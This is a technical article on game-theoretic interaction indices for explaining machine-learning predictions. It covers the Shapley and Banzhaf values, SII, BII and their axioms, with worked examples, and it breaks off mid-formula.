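# Shapley, Banzhaf, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP interaction indices: how their weights differ

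## Crediting features and groups of features

An interaction index is a rule that divides a machine-learning model's prediction among its input features and groups of features that act together. It extends feature attribution, which gives each feature one number for its share in a particular prediction. Much of feature attribution comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how players who work together should divide what they earn. In feature attribution, the players are the features and the earnings are the prediction. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the earnings among single players. Game theorists later developed rules that also credit pairs and larger groups, and machine-learning researchers have since adopted those rules and added their own.

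### From a model to a game

A cooperative game assigns a number to every subset of its players. Here the players are the model's n features, and N is the set of all of them. The value function v gives each subset T of N a number v(T), usually the model's output when only the features in T are present. Four features have 16 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. v(N) is the ordinary prediction, and v(∅) is the output with no features present.

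Most models cannot run on part of an input, so anyone computing v(T) must first decide how to handle the features outside T. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compared 26 explanation methods and found about a dozen conventions. The strictest is to delete the features and train a separate model for every subset. This takes a lot of computation, and the resulting numbers describe many models instead of the one in question. Another convention, which takes less computation, replaces each missing feature with a fixed baseline value, such as zero or the feature's mean. For text, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, removed a word by setting its embedding (the vector that represents the word inside the network) to zero.

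The remaining common option is averaging, which has two versions. Marginal averaging keeps the features in T at their actual values, draws the others from the data without regard to T, and takes the mean output. Conditional averaging draws the others only from cases that match the input on T. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

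The choice can determine whether a feature the model ignores gets credit. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example with two features, x and y, and a model that computes y² and ignores x. The input to explain is x = 5, y = 5, which is very rare. In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. Under conditional averaging, learning either x = 5 or y = 5 identifies the rare case and raises the expected output to 25. The Shapley value therefore splits the rise of 22.5 equally, and x gets 11.25 even though the model never uses it. With a fixed baseline, x gets zero. Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to real data. The model used three of the ten features, but conditional averaging gave credit to the seven unused ones as well.

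Baselines also have a drawback, because tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that changing the baseline from zero to a mean or median can fundamentally change the credits. Every index is computed from the value function v, so no choice of index can correct a v that doesn't measure what the analyst wants to know.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf values

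Take one feature, i, and a set T of other features, the context. The marginal contribution of i in that context is v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T), the change in value when i joins. There are 2^(n−1) possible contexts, and i may matter a great deal in one and not at all in another. Both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, which grew out of the study of voting power, are weighted averages of these changes. With t for the size of T, and with each sum running over every T that leaves out i:

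Shapley value: φ(i) = Σ t!(n − t − 1)!/n! × (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T))

Banzhaf value: β(i) = Σ 1/2^(n−1) × (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T))

The Shapley value weights the change from adding feature i to a set T by the probability that exactly the features in T arrive before i when all n! arrival orders are equally likely. The t features in T can arrive before i in t! orders and the rest after it in (n − t − 1)! orders, so this probability is t!(n − t − 1)!/n!. The Banzhaf value instead includes each of the other features independently with probability one half, so every set T has the same weight.

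With four features, the Shapley weight is 1/4 on the empty context, 1/12 on each of the three contexts of size one and the three of size two, and 1/4 on the context of all three other features, so each size gets a quarter of the total. The Banzhaf weight is 1/8 on every context, so sizes one and two, which include six of the eight contexts, together get three quarters. Neither is obviously the right way to average. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes such a weighting as an assumption about which coalitions are more likely or more relevant.

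The usual argument for the Shapley weights starts from four requirements, or axioms, that a fair division of credit should meet, rather than from queues. Here φ(i, v) is the credit of feature i in game v.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Adding or scaling games adds or scales the credits in the same way | φ(i, cv + dw) = c φ(i, v) + d φ(i, w) |
| Symmetry | Two features that make the same difference in every context get equal credit | If v(T ∪ {i}) = v(T ∪ {j}) for every T without i and j, then φ(i, v) = φ(j, v) |
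| Dummy | A feature that never changes the value gets nothing | If v(T ∪ {i}) = v(T) for every T, then φ(i, v) = 0 |
| Efficiency | The credits add up to the whole change from no features to all of them | Σ φ(i, v) over all i = v(N) − v(∅) |

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four axioms. The Banzhaf value meets the first three but not efficiency, because its credits can sum to less or more than the worth of the full set of features. In a game worth 1 only when all three features are present, each feature makes a difference to one of the four subsets of the other two, so each gets 1/4 and the total is 3/4. In the three-feature majority game, worth 1 when at least two features are present, each feature makes a difference to two of the four subsets, so each gets 1/2 and the total is 3/2. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/3 in both games.

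The axioms apply to the game v, not to the model behind it, so Sundararajan and Najmi's unused feature x could get credit without breaking the dummy axiom. Conditional averaging produced a game in which x was not a dummy.

### What single credits leave out

With two features, an AND game outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, while an OR game outputs 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Shapley and Banzhaf both put weight 1/2 on the empty context and 1/2 on the context containing the other feature. In the AND game, each feature adds 0 alone and 1 when the other is present. In the OR game, it adds 1 alone and 0 when the other is present. Each feature's credit is 1/2 in both games, so the games get the same explanation, although the features are useless without each other in the AND game and duplicate each other in the OR game.

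This loss matters in ordinary models too. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, a guide to shapiq, a Python package for computing interactions, compares two otherwise similar Californian houses near the ocean, one close to San Francisco at $454,000 and one far from any major centre at $210,000. For the first house, the Shapley values of longitude and latitude are both positive. When pairs can also receive credit, latitude's own share vanishes, because it came entirely from the combination with longitude that places the house near San Francisco.

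A direct test for such a combination is to ask whether the effect of one feature changes when the other is present. For features i and j in context T, the pair's joint effect is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The table gives it for the empty context, next to the credits, in four games. These are the AND and OR games, a plain sum in which each feature adds 1/2 regardless of the other, and an exclusive OR, which is worth 1 when exactly one feature is present.

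| Game | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Credit of each feature | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Sum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Exclusive OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The exclusive OR is the most misleading of the four. Each feature raises the output by 1 in one context and lowers it by 1 in the other, so its average effect is zero, and a reader who saw only the credits would conclude that neither feature matters. *Null importance* (2026) gives this kind of cancellation as a reason not to treat zero credit as proof that a feature has no effect, even though features with no effect do get zero credit.

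The joint effect is a net figure, which *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) interprets as synergy minus redundancy. On this interpretation, a positive value means that synergy outweighs redundancy, and a zero could mean that the two cancel rather than that both are absent.

### Joint effects of larger groups

The same construction works for a group of any size. The discrete derivative of a group S in context T, written Δ(S; T) here, is the joint effect of S beyond the effects of its smaller subgroups. For a single feature it is the marginal contribution. For a larger group, pick any member j, compute the derivative of the remaining members with j present, and subtract the derivative of those members with j absent. The order in which one picks the members makes no difference, and the result is an alternating sum over the subsets L of S:

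Δ(S; T) = Σ (−1)^(s − |L|) v(T ∪ L)

where s is the size of S and |L| the size of L.

The majority game shows how to calculate the derivative of a triple. With no other features present, features 1 and 2 have a joint effect of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because they make a majority together but not separately. When feature 3 is already present, either of them completes the majority and adding the other changes nothing, so their joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The derivative of the triple is the second joint effect minus the first, −1 − 1 = −2. The alternating sum gives the same result, 1 − 3 = −2, since the full set contributes 1, each of the three pairs contributes −1, and all smaller sets contribute 0.

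Dhamdhere and colleagues call −2 a non-intuitive number, and it is an odd share of a prediction that never exceeds 1. It is easier to defend as a description of the game, because the joint effect of two features falls by 2 when the third is added. Much of the disagreement over interaction indices arises because they are used both to measure joint effects and to divide up a fixed total, and an index that does the first well may not do the second well.

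### Möbius coefficients and unanimity games

A group has a different discrete derivative in each context. The one in the empty context is its Möbius coefficient. For a set R of size r,

m(R) = Σ (−1)^(r − t) v(T), summed over all subsets T of R.

With two features, the four coefficients are v(∅), v({1}) − v(∅), v({2}) − v(∅), and v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). Their sum is v({1, 2}) because all the other terms cancel. In general, the value of any set is the sum of the coefficients of its subsets, including the empty set. In the majority game, each single feature has coefficient 0, each of the three pairs has 1, and the triple has −2, so the full set has value 3 − 2 = 1.

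The unanimity game of a set R is worth 1 when every feature in R is present and 0 otherwise. It is the logical AND of those features, and features outside R don't affect it. Any game is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by its Möbius coefficient. For example, the majority game is the AND of features 1 and 2, plus the AND of 1 and 3, plus the AND of 2 and 3, minus twice the AND of all three. The OR of features 1 and 2 is feature 1 plus feature 2 minus their AND.

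A game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in only one way. If two different sums gave the same game, their difference would be a sum with some non-zero coefficients that equals 0 on every set. Let R be a smallest set with a non-zero coefficient. Every other set with a non-zero coefficient is at least as large as R, so it does not fit inside R, and its unanimity game is worth 0 on R. The sum's value on R is then R's non-zero coefficient, which contradicts the sum being 0 on every set. Unanimity games therefore form a basis for all games, a result that Béal, Manea and colleagues (2018) trace to Shapley's original paper.

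If a rule is linear, its credits for the unanimity games determine its credits for every other game by addition. For the Shapley value, the other three axioms fix the unanimity-game credits. In the unanimity game of R, the features outside R are dummies and get nothing. The r features inside are interchangeable and get equal shares, and the shares must add up to 1, so each must be 1/r. For a general game, φ(i) is therefore the sum of m(R)/r over all sets R that contain i. The Banzhaf value instead gives each member of R a share of 1/2^(r−1), which is the chance that r − 1 coin tosses all come up "present". In the majority game, each feature's Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3 and its Banzhaf value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/4 = 1/2, as before.

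Discrete derivatives and Möbius coefficients carry the same information. The derivative Δ(S; T) is the sum of m(R) over every R that contains S and lies inside S ∪ T. In the majority game, the derivative for features 1 and 2 with feature 3 present is the coefficient of the pair plus the coefficient of the triple, 1 − 2 = −1. Any weighted sum of derivatives over contexts can therefore be rewritten as a weighted sum of coefficients, and vice versa.

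The second form makes it easier to see how an index handles large interactions. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) treats each building block as a pure interaction among its members and classifies attribution and interaction methods by how they distribute it. If R is small enough to receive credit itself, an obvious option is to give it the whole amount, but the choice is harder when R is larger than any group on the list.

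### Four features and one unit of credit

The smallest game that shows the difficulty clearly has four features. Its output is 1 when all four are present and 0 for the other fifteen subsets. This is the unanimity game of the full set N, whose only non-zero Möbius coefficient is m(N) = 1.

Suppose an explanation can credit single features and pairs but nothing larger, so its maximum order, ℓ, is 2. Credit can then go to four single features and six pairs, none of which produces any output by itself. Features 1 and 2 have a joint effect of 1 when 3 and 4 are both present, and 0 in the other three contexts. Adding feature 1 alone changes the output only when 2, 3 and 4 are all present. The credit an index gives a pair or a single feature in this game therefore equals the weight it puts on the context where all other features are present, which makes the game useful for comparing weights.

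The four axioms extend naturally to groups. Linearity carries over unchanged. Symmetry now also says that swapping one interchangeable feature for another leaves a group's credit the same, the dummy axiom gives zero to every group that contains a dummy, and efficiency asks that the credits of all groups of size 1 to ℓ add up to v(N) − v(∅). In the four-feature game, symmetry gives every single feature the same credit, a, and every pair the same credit, b. No feature is a dummy. Efficiency adds one equation:

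4a + 6b = 1.

When one unit of four-way credit is spread over four single features and six pairs, the axioms give only one equation for two unknowns, the credit for the single features and the credit for the pairs. All the credit can go to the single features, all of it to the pairs, or any mixture, including negative credit on one side and more than one unit on the other. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) identify this loss of uniqueness as the central obstacle to extending the Shapley value from features to groups. The existing indices divide the unit differently, and some of them do not keep the total at 1.

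## The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, 1972 to 1999

The earliest interaction indices measure how strongly the members of a group act together, to supplement the credit given to each member. Their inventors were not trying to divide one unit of credit among features and pairs, so the indices do not satisfy the equation 4a + 6b = 1 from the four-feature AND game. Two of these indices, the Shapley interaction index (SII) and the Banzhaf interaction index (BII), extend the single-feature values of the same names to groups of any size.

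### From pairs to larger groups

The first measure for pairs probably came from the game theorist Guillermo Owen. The main subject of Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, is a function on an n-dimensional cube that agrees with the game v at the corners. According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (2006), the fifth section of Owen's paper also defines an interaction between two players. Owen restricted it to superadditive games, in which two separate groups are never worth less together than the sum of what they are worth apart. The formula is a weighted average of the pair's joint effects over all contexts T that leave out i and j:

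I({i, j}) = Σ t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)! × Δ({i, j}; T)

With four features, the weight is 1/3 on the empty context, 1/6 on each context containing one other feature, and 1/3 on the context containing both other features.

Murofushi and Soneda arrived at the same formula in a 1993 Japanese conference paper, apparently without knowing of Owen's. They worked on the mathematics of decisions with several criteria, where the "players" are criteria such as price and comfort, v(T) is the weight of a set of criteria taken together, and there is no money to divide. Two criteria that overlap weigh less together than the sum of their separate weights, and two that reinforce each other weigh more. Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, report that Murofushi and Soneda borrowed their concepts from multiattribute utility theory and read the formula as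 a kind of average of the value added by putting i and j together. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An interaction index for multichoice games*, explain that in one common family of decision models, a positive index makes the overall score behave more like the minimum of the two ratings, a graded version of AND, and a negative index makes it behave more like the maximum, a graded version of OR.

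Marc Roubens proposed a version with equal, Banzhaf-style weights in 1996, and Michel Grabisch extended the Shapley-style version to groups of any size in 1997. In 1999 the two derived both indices from axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*. They write in the introduction that, to their knowledge, no one had considered interaction in cooperative game theory. They evidently missed Owen's pair formula, although they cite his 1972 paper for its multilinear extension.

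### What linearity, dummy and symmetry settle

Grabisch and Roubens add their axioms one at a time and work out how each affects the form of the index. They set v(∅) = 0, which is always possible by subtracting v(∅) from every value.

Linearity makes the index a weighted sum of the values v(T). Each group S has its own weight for every subset T of the features, so with four features each group has 16 weights.

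The dummy axiom removes most of them. In the 1999 paper, a dummy is a feature i that adds the same amount, v({i}), in every context. A feature that never changes the value is the special case where this amount is zero. The axiom requires that a dummy get v({i}) as its own credit and that any larger group containing it get zero. For example, take the pair {1, 2} in a game with four features, and consider the unanimity game of features 2, 3 and 4. Feature 1 is a dummy there, so the pair must get zero. Only {2, 3, 4} and the full set have value 1, so their constants must cancel. Now take the unanimity game of features 2 and 3, where feature 1 is again a dummy. Four subsets have value 1: the two above, whose constants already cancel, and {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, whose constants must therefore cancel as well.

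Repeating the argument for smaller sets shows that any two subsets that differ only by feature 1 have opposite constants. The same is true for feature 2. So for each context T, a subset of {3, 4}, the constants on v(T ∪ {1, 2}), v(T ∪ {1}), v(T ∪ {2}) and v(T) are p, −p, −p and p. This is the sign pattern of the discrete derivative, so the index can depend on the game only through the pair's joint effects. It is determined by four constants, one for each context, instead of sixteen.

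Symmetry then makes the constants depend on sizes alone, since relabelling the features must not change the result. Every index that meets the three axioms has the cardinal form

I(S) = Σ p(s, t) × Δ(S; T), summed over all T that leave out S,

where the constants p(s, t) may also vary with n, the number of features in the game.

With four features, the linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms leave ten constants: four for single features, three for pairs, two for triples and one for the full set. The dummy axiom makes the weights for a single feature sum to 1, because a dummy's credit must equal v({i}). It puts no similar constraint on larger groups, because a group containing a dummy gets zero whatever the weights are. An index that doubled the credit of every pair, or reversed its sign, would still satisfy all three axioms. The original efficiency axiom, which requires the credits of single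 features to add up to the total, makes the single-feature weights the Shapley weights but does not constrain the other six constants.

### The recursive axiom

To connect the credits of groups with those of single features, Grabisch and Roubens ask what a merged player should be worth. Suppose that i and j always join or stay out together, as one player [ij]. The value of [ij] should be the value of i in a game without j, plus the value of j in a game without i, plus whatever the two gain or lose by cooperating. The last part is their interaction:

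I({i, j}) = φ([ij]) − φ(i, without j) − φ(j, without i)

All three games on the right have n − 1 players, so all three values put the same weight on a context T. They average the changes v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T), v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) and v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T), respectively. Subtracting the last two from the first leaves the pair's joint effect. A pair's weight on a context of size t is therefore the same as a single player's weight on a context of that size in a game with one player fewer.

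For larger groups there are two equivalent generalizations. One subtracts from the value of the merged group the interactions of all its smaller subgroups, each in the absence of the group's other members. The other, which Fujimoto and colleagues simply call the recursive axiom, compares the presence of a member with its absence. For every j in S,

I(S) = I(S without j, when j is always present) − I(S without j, when j is absent).

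Both terms on the right come from games on the remaining n − 1 features. A set T is worth v(T) in the game where j is absent, and v(T ∪ {j}) − v({j}) in the game where j is always present. Subtracting v({j}) only ensures that the empty set is worth zero.

In the four-feature AND game, the axiom makes the Shapley-based interaction index of features 1 and 2 equal to feature 1's Shapley value when feature 2 is always present, minus its value when feature 2 is absent. With feature 2 present, the remaining game is the AND of features 1, 3 and 4, where feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/3. With feature 2 absent, the output is always zero, so feature 1's value is zero and the pair's index is 1/3. Similarly, the index of features 1, 2 and 3 is the index of features 1 and 2 with feature 3 present, minus their index with feature 3 absent. With feature 3 present, the remaining game is the AND of features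 1, 2 and 4, where the index of features 1 and 2 is 1/2, the Shapley value of each feature in a two-feature AND game. With feature 3 absent, their index is zero, so the triple's index is 1/2. The index of all four features is 1.

In the three-feature majority game, features 1 and 3 form an OR game when feature 2 is present, since either completes the majority. They form an AND game when feature 2 is absent, since both are then necessary. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2 in each game, so the index of features 1 and 2 is zero. Their joint effect is +1 without feature 3 and −1 with it, which averages to zero. As Fujimoto and colleagues note, a zero index means only that the members of a group have no simultaneous interaction on average. The index of the triple, which is −2, shows how the third feature changes the pair's joint effect.

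Each use of the recursive axiom removes one feature from both the group and the game, so the number of features outside the group stays at n − s. After s − 1 uses, the group has one feature and the game has n − s + 1. The weight p(s, t) in a game with n features therefore equals p(1, t) in a game with n − s + 1 features. Any linear, symmetric rule for single features that satisfies the dummy axiom extends in this way to exactly one interaction index.

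### The two sets of weights

Starting from the Shapley value, the recursive axiom gives the Shapley interaction index, and starting from the Banzhaf value, it gives the Banzhaf interaction index. As before, the sums run over all contexts T that leave out S:

SII: I(S) = Σ t!(n − s − t)!/(n − s + 1)! × Δ(S; T)

BII: I(S) = Σ 1/2^(n−s) × Δ(S; T)

For a single feature, s = 1 and the formulas reduce to the Shapley and Banzhaf values. For a pair, the SII formula is Owen's.

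SII weights come from treating S as a single player and placing it in a random order with the n − s features outside S. The weight of a context T is the probability that the features in T, and no others, come before S. The orders are counted as they are for the Shapley value, but with n − s + 1 players instead of n. For example, if S contains features 1 and 2 in a four-feature game, there are six orders of S, feature 3 and feature 4. Feature 3 alone comes before S in only one of them, so the context {3} has weight 1/6.

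Like the Banzhaf value, BII treats all 2^(n−s) contexts as equally likely, so it needs no ordering. In terms of Owen's multilinear extension, SII is the average of the derivative along the main diagonal of the cube, and BII is the derivative at the centre.

The table shows the weight on one context of each size when there are four features.

| Size of S | SII, t = 0 | SII, t = 1 | SII, t = 2 | SII, t = 3 | BII, any t |
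|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | – | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |

With four features, the two indices agree for triples and for the full set, and differ only slightly for pairs. The gap widens quickly as the number of features grows. SII gives every context size the same total weight, so the empty context and the full context each get 1/(n − s + 1). For a pair among 20 features, that is 1/19, whereas BII gives each of these two contexts 1/262,144. SII therefore reflects much more of what two features do on their own or in the complete input, while BII mostly reflects what they do when about half of the other features are present.

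### Merging two features

The Banzhaf value has its own substitute for efficiency. Under an axiom called 2-efficiency, the credits of any two players must add up to the credit of the single player they become when they merge:

φ(i) + φ(j) = φ([ij])

Grabisch and Roubens show that only the Banzhaf value satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and 2-efficiency. Under 2-efficiency, φ(i) + φ(j) equals the merged player's credit, which depends only on values in which i and j are both present or both absent. The values with just one of them present must therefore cancel in the sum. This happens only if contexts of adjacent sizes have the same weight, so all contexts have equal weight. Comparing the remaining terms shows that this weight halves with each additional player. A lone player's weight is 1, so the weight with n players is 1/2^(n−1).

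In the four-feature AND game, merging features 1 and 2 preserves their total Banzhaf value but not their total Shapley value. The merger produces a three-player AND game. The two features had Banzhaf values of 1/8 each, and the merged player has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Their Shapley values were 1/4 each, or 1/2 together, but the merged player's Shapley value is 1/3.

Generalized 2-efficiency extends the requirement to interactions with other features. For any group S that contains neither i nor j,

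I(S ∪ {[ij]}) in the merged game = I(S ∪ {i}) + I(S ∪ {j}) in the original game.

Suppose an analyst of Californian house prices treats longitude and latitude as one feature, location, so that the model always has both or neither. The BII of location and house size is then the BII of longitude and house size plus that of latitude and house size. SII does not always add up this way. In the AND game, the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} each have an SII of 1/3, for a total of 2/3, but after features 1 and 2 are merged, the new pair has an SII of 1/2. The BII of each original pair is 1/4, and the BII of the new pair is their sum, 1/2.

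This property allows a second derivation of BII that does not use a recursive axiom. Grabisch and Roubens prove that BII is the only index that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, generalized 2-efficiency and a limit condition. The limit condition requires the index of a group to equal its discrete derivative when the game has no other players. A condition like this is necessary because generalized 2-efficiency does not fix the scale. If an index satisfies it, doubling the credit of every pair gives another index that also does.

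### Totals larger and smaller than the prediction

In the four-feature AND game, each group's credit is the weight shown in the earlier table for its largest context. Adding the credits by group size gives these running totals for an output of 1.

| Group size | Number of groups | SII of each | BII of each | SII total so far | BII total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 |
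| 2 | 6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The credits for single features and pairs therefore sum to 3 under SII and 2 under BII. These totals depend on the number of features. In an AND game with n features, the output with all features present is 1, but the SII credits up to pairs sum to 1 + n/2, which is 11 for 20 features. The BII credits sum to n²/2^(n−1), which is less than 0.001 for 20 features.

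The Shapley values of the single features already add up to the total, so SII can satisfy efficiency only if the scores of all larger groups sum to zero. As Tsai and colleagues point out, in general they don't. They do in a game with no interactions, where every group of two or more gets zero. In the majority game, each pair also gets zero, so SII adds up to the total of 1 at maximum order 2, but including the triple brings the sum down to −1. BII may not add up to the total even when only single features are counted.

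In the two-feature AND game, both indices give each feature a credit of 1/2 and the pair a credit of 1, so the credits total 2 where the game's output is 1. The entire output is the joint effect, which is counted twice. Each feature receives half of it, because the other feature is present in half of the contexts, and the pair then receives all of it again. In the two-feature OR game, the joint effect is −1, and counting it twice makes the total 0 where the output is 1.

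Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the index. Grabisch and Roubens write that interaction has no meaning for a single player, and they include single players only because the general formula reduces to an ordinary value for them. A single player's credit and a pair's credit are then different measurements, and there is no reason to add them. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, defend SII on these grounds within game theory. Once the players have shared out the total, giving a pair of them a further share would make no sense, so the interaction index is extra information about which groups work well together. They add that machine learning is different when the aim is to split a model's behaviour into direct and interaction effects. In that case it does make sense to give a pair its own share, separate from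 those of its members, and efficiency over groups becomes a reasonable requirement.

Neither index depends on the maximum order. A pair has the same SII whether the explanation stops at pairs or continues to groups of ten. Such an index could satisfy efficiency at every maximum order only if, in every game, the credits of all pairs summed to zero, and so did those of all triples and of each larger group size. Later corrected versions of SII do satisfy efficiency, but their values depend on the maximum order.

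### Objections to the recursive axiom, and a replacement

Most criticism of the 1999 derivation concerns the recursive axiom. Fujimoto and colleagues call it "rather technical" and "tailor-made". They also note that, under this axiom, the credits of single features determine all the others, so the other axioms add little for groups. Tsai and colleagues object that it is less natural than the original Shapley axioms and ensures only uniqueness, potentially sacrificing other properties, namely efficiency over groups, which SII lacks.

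The charge that the recursive axiom is merely technical seems too harsh. Tsai and colleagues themselves paraphrase it as a question about how the presence or absence of feature j influences the share of the group, which is close to what most people would mean by an interaction. The discrete derivative already has this structure, and the axiom carries it from individual contexts to the averages. Ridaoui and colleagues built on the idea again for games in which players can take part at several levels instead of only joining or staying out.

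There is more than one way to turn "presence or absence" into a formula. Casajus and Tido Takeng (2021), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Owen value*, use the effect of one player's departure on another player's payoff. In the four-feature AND game, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/4, which falls to zero if feature 2 leaves, so the effect is 1/4. The recursive axiom gives 1/3 because it compares feature 2's absence with its guaranteed presence, whereas in the ordinary game feature 2 may or may not have arrived before feature 1.

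Fujimoto and colleagues replace the recursive axiom with a condition on partnerships. A partnership is a group whose members change nothing until all of them are present. In the four-feature AND game, features 1 and 2 are a partnership, because either of them without the other leaves every value at zero. For a partnership P in any context T, all but two terms of the discrete derivative cancel, and

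Δ(P; T) = v(T ∪ P) − v(T).

This is also the marginal contribution of P when it counts as a single player. Reduced partnership consistency requires the interaction index of a partnership to equal the value of that single player in the merged game. Both are averages of these marginal contributions. For features 1 and 2 in the AND game, the merged game is a three-player AND, so the index must be 1/3 if single players get their Shapley values and 1/4 if they get their Banzhaf values.

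A condition on partnerships is enough to determine the index for every game. In the unanimity game of a set R, any group S inside R is a partnership. Merging S into one player gives a unanimity game with r − s + 1 essential players, where r and s are the sizes of R and S. The index of S must therefore be 1/(r − s + 1) in the Shapley case and 1/2^(r−s) in the Banzhaf case. A group that is not inside R contains a dummy and gets zero. Linearity extends these values to all other games.

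Fujimoto and colleagues prove that reduced partnership consistency is equivalent to the recursive axiom for linear, symmetric indices that satisfy a version of the dummy axiom for partnerships. Under that version, a partnership that adds the same amount in every context gets a credit equal to its worth, which also fixes the scale that the original dummy axiom left open for groups. Reduced partnership consistency is easier to justify than the recursive axiom, since it only requires that a partnership be treated the same as the single player it resembles. But it leads to the same two indices, so the objection that the credits fail to add up still applies.

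Other conditions on partnerships are also plausible. Marichal and Roubens propose another extension of the Shapley value, the chaining interaction index. All n features arrive in random order, with no fusing, and T is the set of features outside S that have arrived by the time the last member of S arrives. In the four-feature AND game, a pair's credit is the probability that the last feature to arrive belongs to the pair, which is 1/2. Single features keep their Shapley values of 1/4.

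The chaining index violates reduced partnership consistency but satisfies a condition that Fujimoto and colleagues call partnership allocation. This condition requires a partnership's credit to be a multiple of each member's credit, with a multiplier that depends only on the size of the partnership. For a pair, the chaining index's multiplier is always 2. SII's multiplier for a pair varies with the game, and is 4/3 in the four-feature AND game but 3/2 in the three-feature one. Someone who wants single features to have their Shapley values must therefore choose between the two conditions on partnerships, whereas BII satisfies both.

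## Weights as probabilities and as best approximations, 1988 to 2011

SII, BII and the chaining index treat partnerships differently, but all three average a group's joint effects over contexts, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Each weight can therefore be interpreted as the probability of finding the group in a particular context. The same weights also arise in statistics when an analyst fits a simpler formula as closely as possible to a complicated game, because some of the formula's coefficients are interaction indices. Later proposals in machine learning rely on both interpretations.

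### Weights that are probabilities

Linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry allow an index's constants p(s, t) to have any sign and any scale. Fujimoto and colleagues study the indices whose constants, for each group S, are non-negative and sum to 1 over all contexts, which they call cardinal-probabilistic. An index that meets these conditions without symmetry is only probabilistic, and it may give the contexts {3} and {4} different weights.

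The dummy partnership axiom makes the weights sum to 1. It sets a partnership's index equal to its worth if the partnership adds the same amount in every context. In the unanimity game of S, the group S has a joint effect of 1 in every context, so its index is the sum of its weights. S is also a partnership worth 1 in that game, so the axiom sets this sum to 1.

Two monotonicity axioms restrict the signs of the indices. Under the first, if adding a feature never lowers the value of a game, no single feature may get negative credit. The second covers k-monotone games, in which no group of two to k features has a negative joint effect in any context, and requires that no such group have a negative index.

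To see how this excludes negative weights, suppose the pair {1, 2} in a four-feature game had a negative weight on the context {3}. Fujimoto and colleagues show how to construct a game in which no pair has a negative joint effect in any context, and features 1 and 2 have a joint effect of 1 in the context {3} and 0 in the other three contexts. The pair's index in that game would equal the weight on {3}, so it would be negative even though no joint effect is negative.

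Together with symmetry and additivity (the credits for a sum of two games are the sums of the credits for each game), these axioms allow only the cardinal-probabilistic indices. Additivity and monotonicity imply full linearity, so it need not be assumed.

The theorem applies to rules that work for any number of features, and this requirement restricts the weights. Adding a fifth feature that never matters to a four-feature game must leave the credits unchanged. For the pair {1, 2}, the context {3} in the four-feature game corresponds to the contexts {3} and {3, 5} in the five-feature game, so the weights of those two contexts must add up to the weight of {3} in the four-feature game. SII satisfies this condition, with a weight of 1/6 in the four-feature game and 1/12 + 1/12 in the five-feature game.

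A rule that considers a pair only when exactly one other feature is present would fail this condition. With four features, the rule puts weight 1/2 on {3} and 1/2 on {4}, which is a valid probability distribution. In the five-feature game, the weights on {3} and {3, 5} should therefore sum to 1/2. But the rule's zero weight on the empty context forces zero weight on {5}, and by symmetry on every context of size one, including {3}. Its zero weight on {3, 4} likewise forces zero weight on every context of size two, including {3, 5}.

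### The multilinear extension and the integral form

Owen's multilinear extension of a game gives its expected value when each feature i is present with probability xᵢ, independently of the others. The unanimity game of R is worth 1 only if all of R is present, so its expected value is the product of the probabilities of R's members. For a general game,

g(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ m(R) × (product of xᵢ over all i in R), summed over all sets R.

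The four-feature AND game has the extension x₁x₂x₃x₄, and the three-feature majority game has x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃. Differentiating the extension once with respect to each feature in S gives the expected discrete derivative of S. For features 1 and 2 in the majority game, the result is 1 − 2x₃.

Now let every feature outside S be present with the same probability, x. A particular context T of size t then occurs with probability x^t (1 − x)^(n−s−t). Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the weights of every cardinal-probabilistic index are averages of these probabilities:

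p(s, t) = ∫ x^t (1 − x)^(n−s−t) dF_s(x), from 0 to 1,

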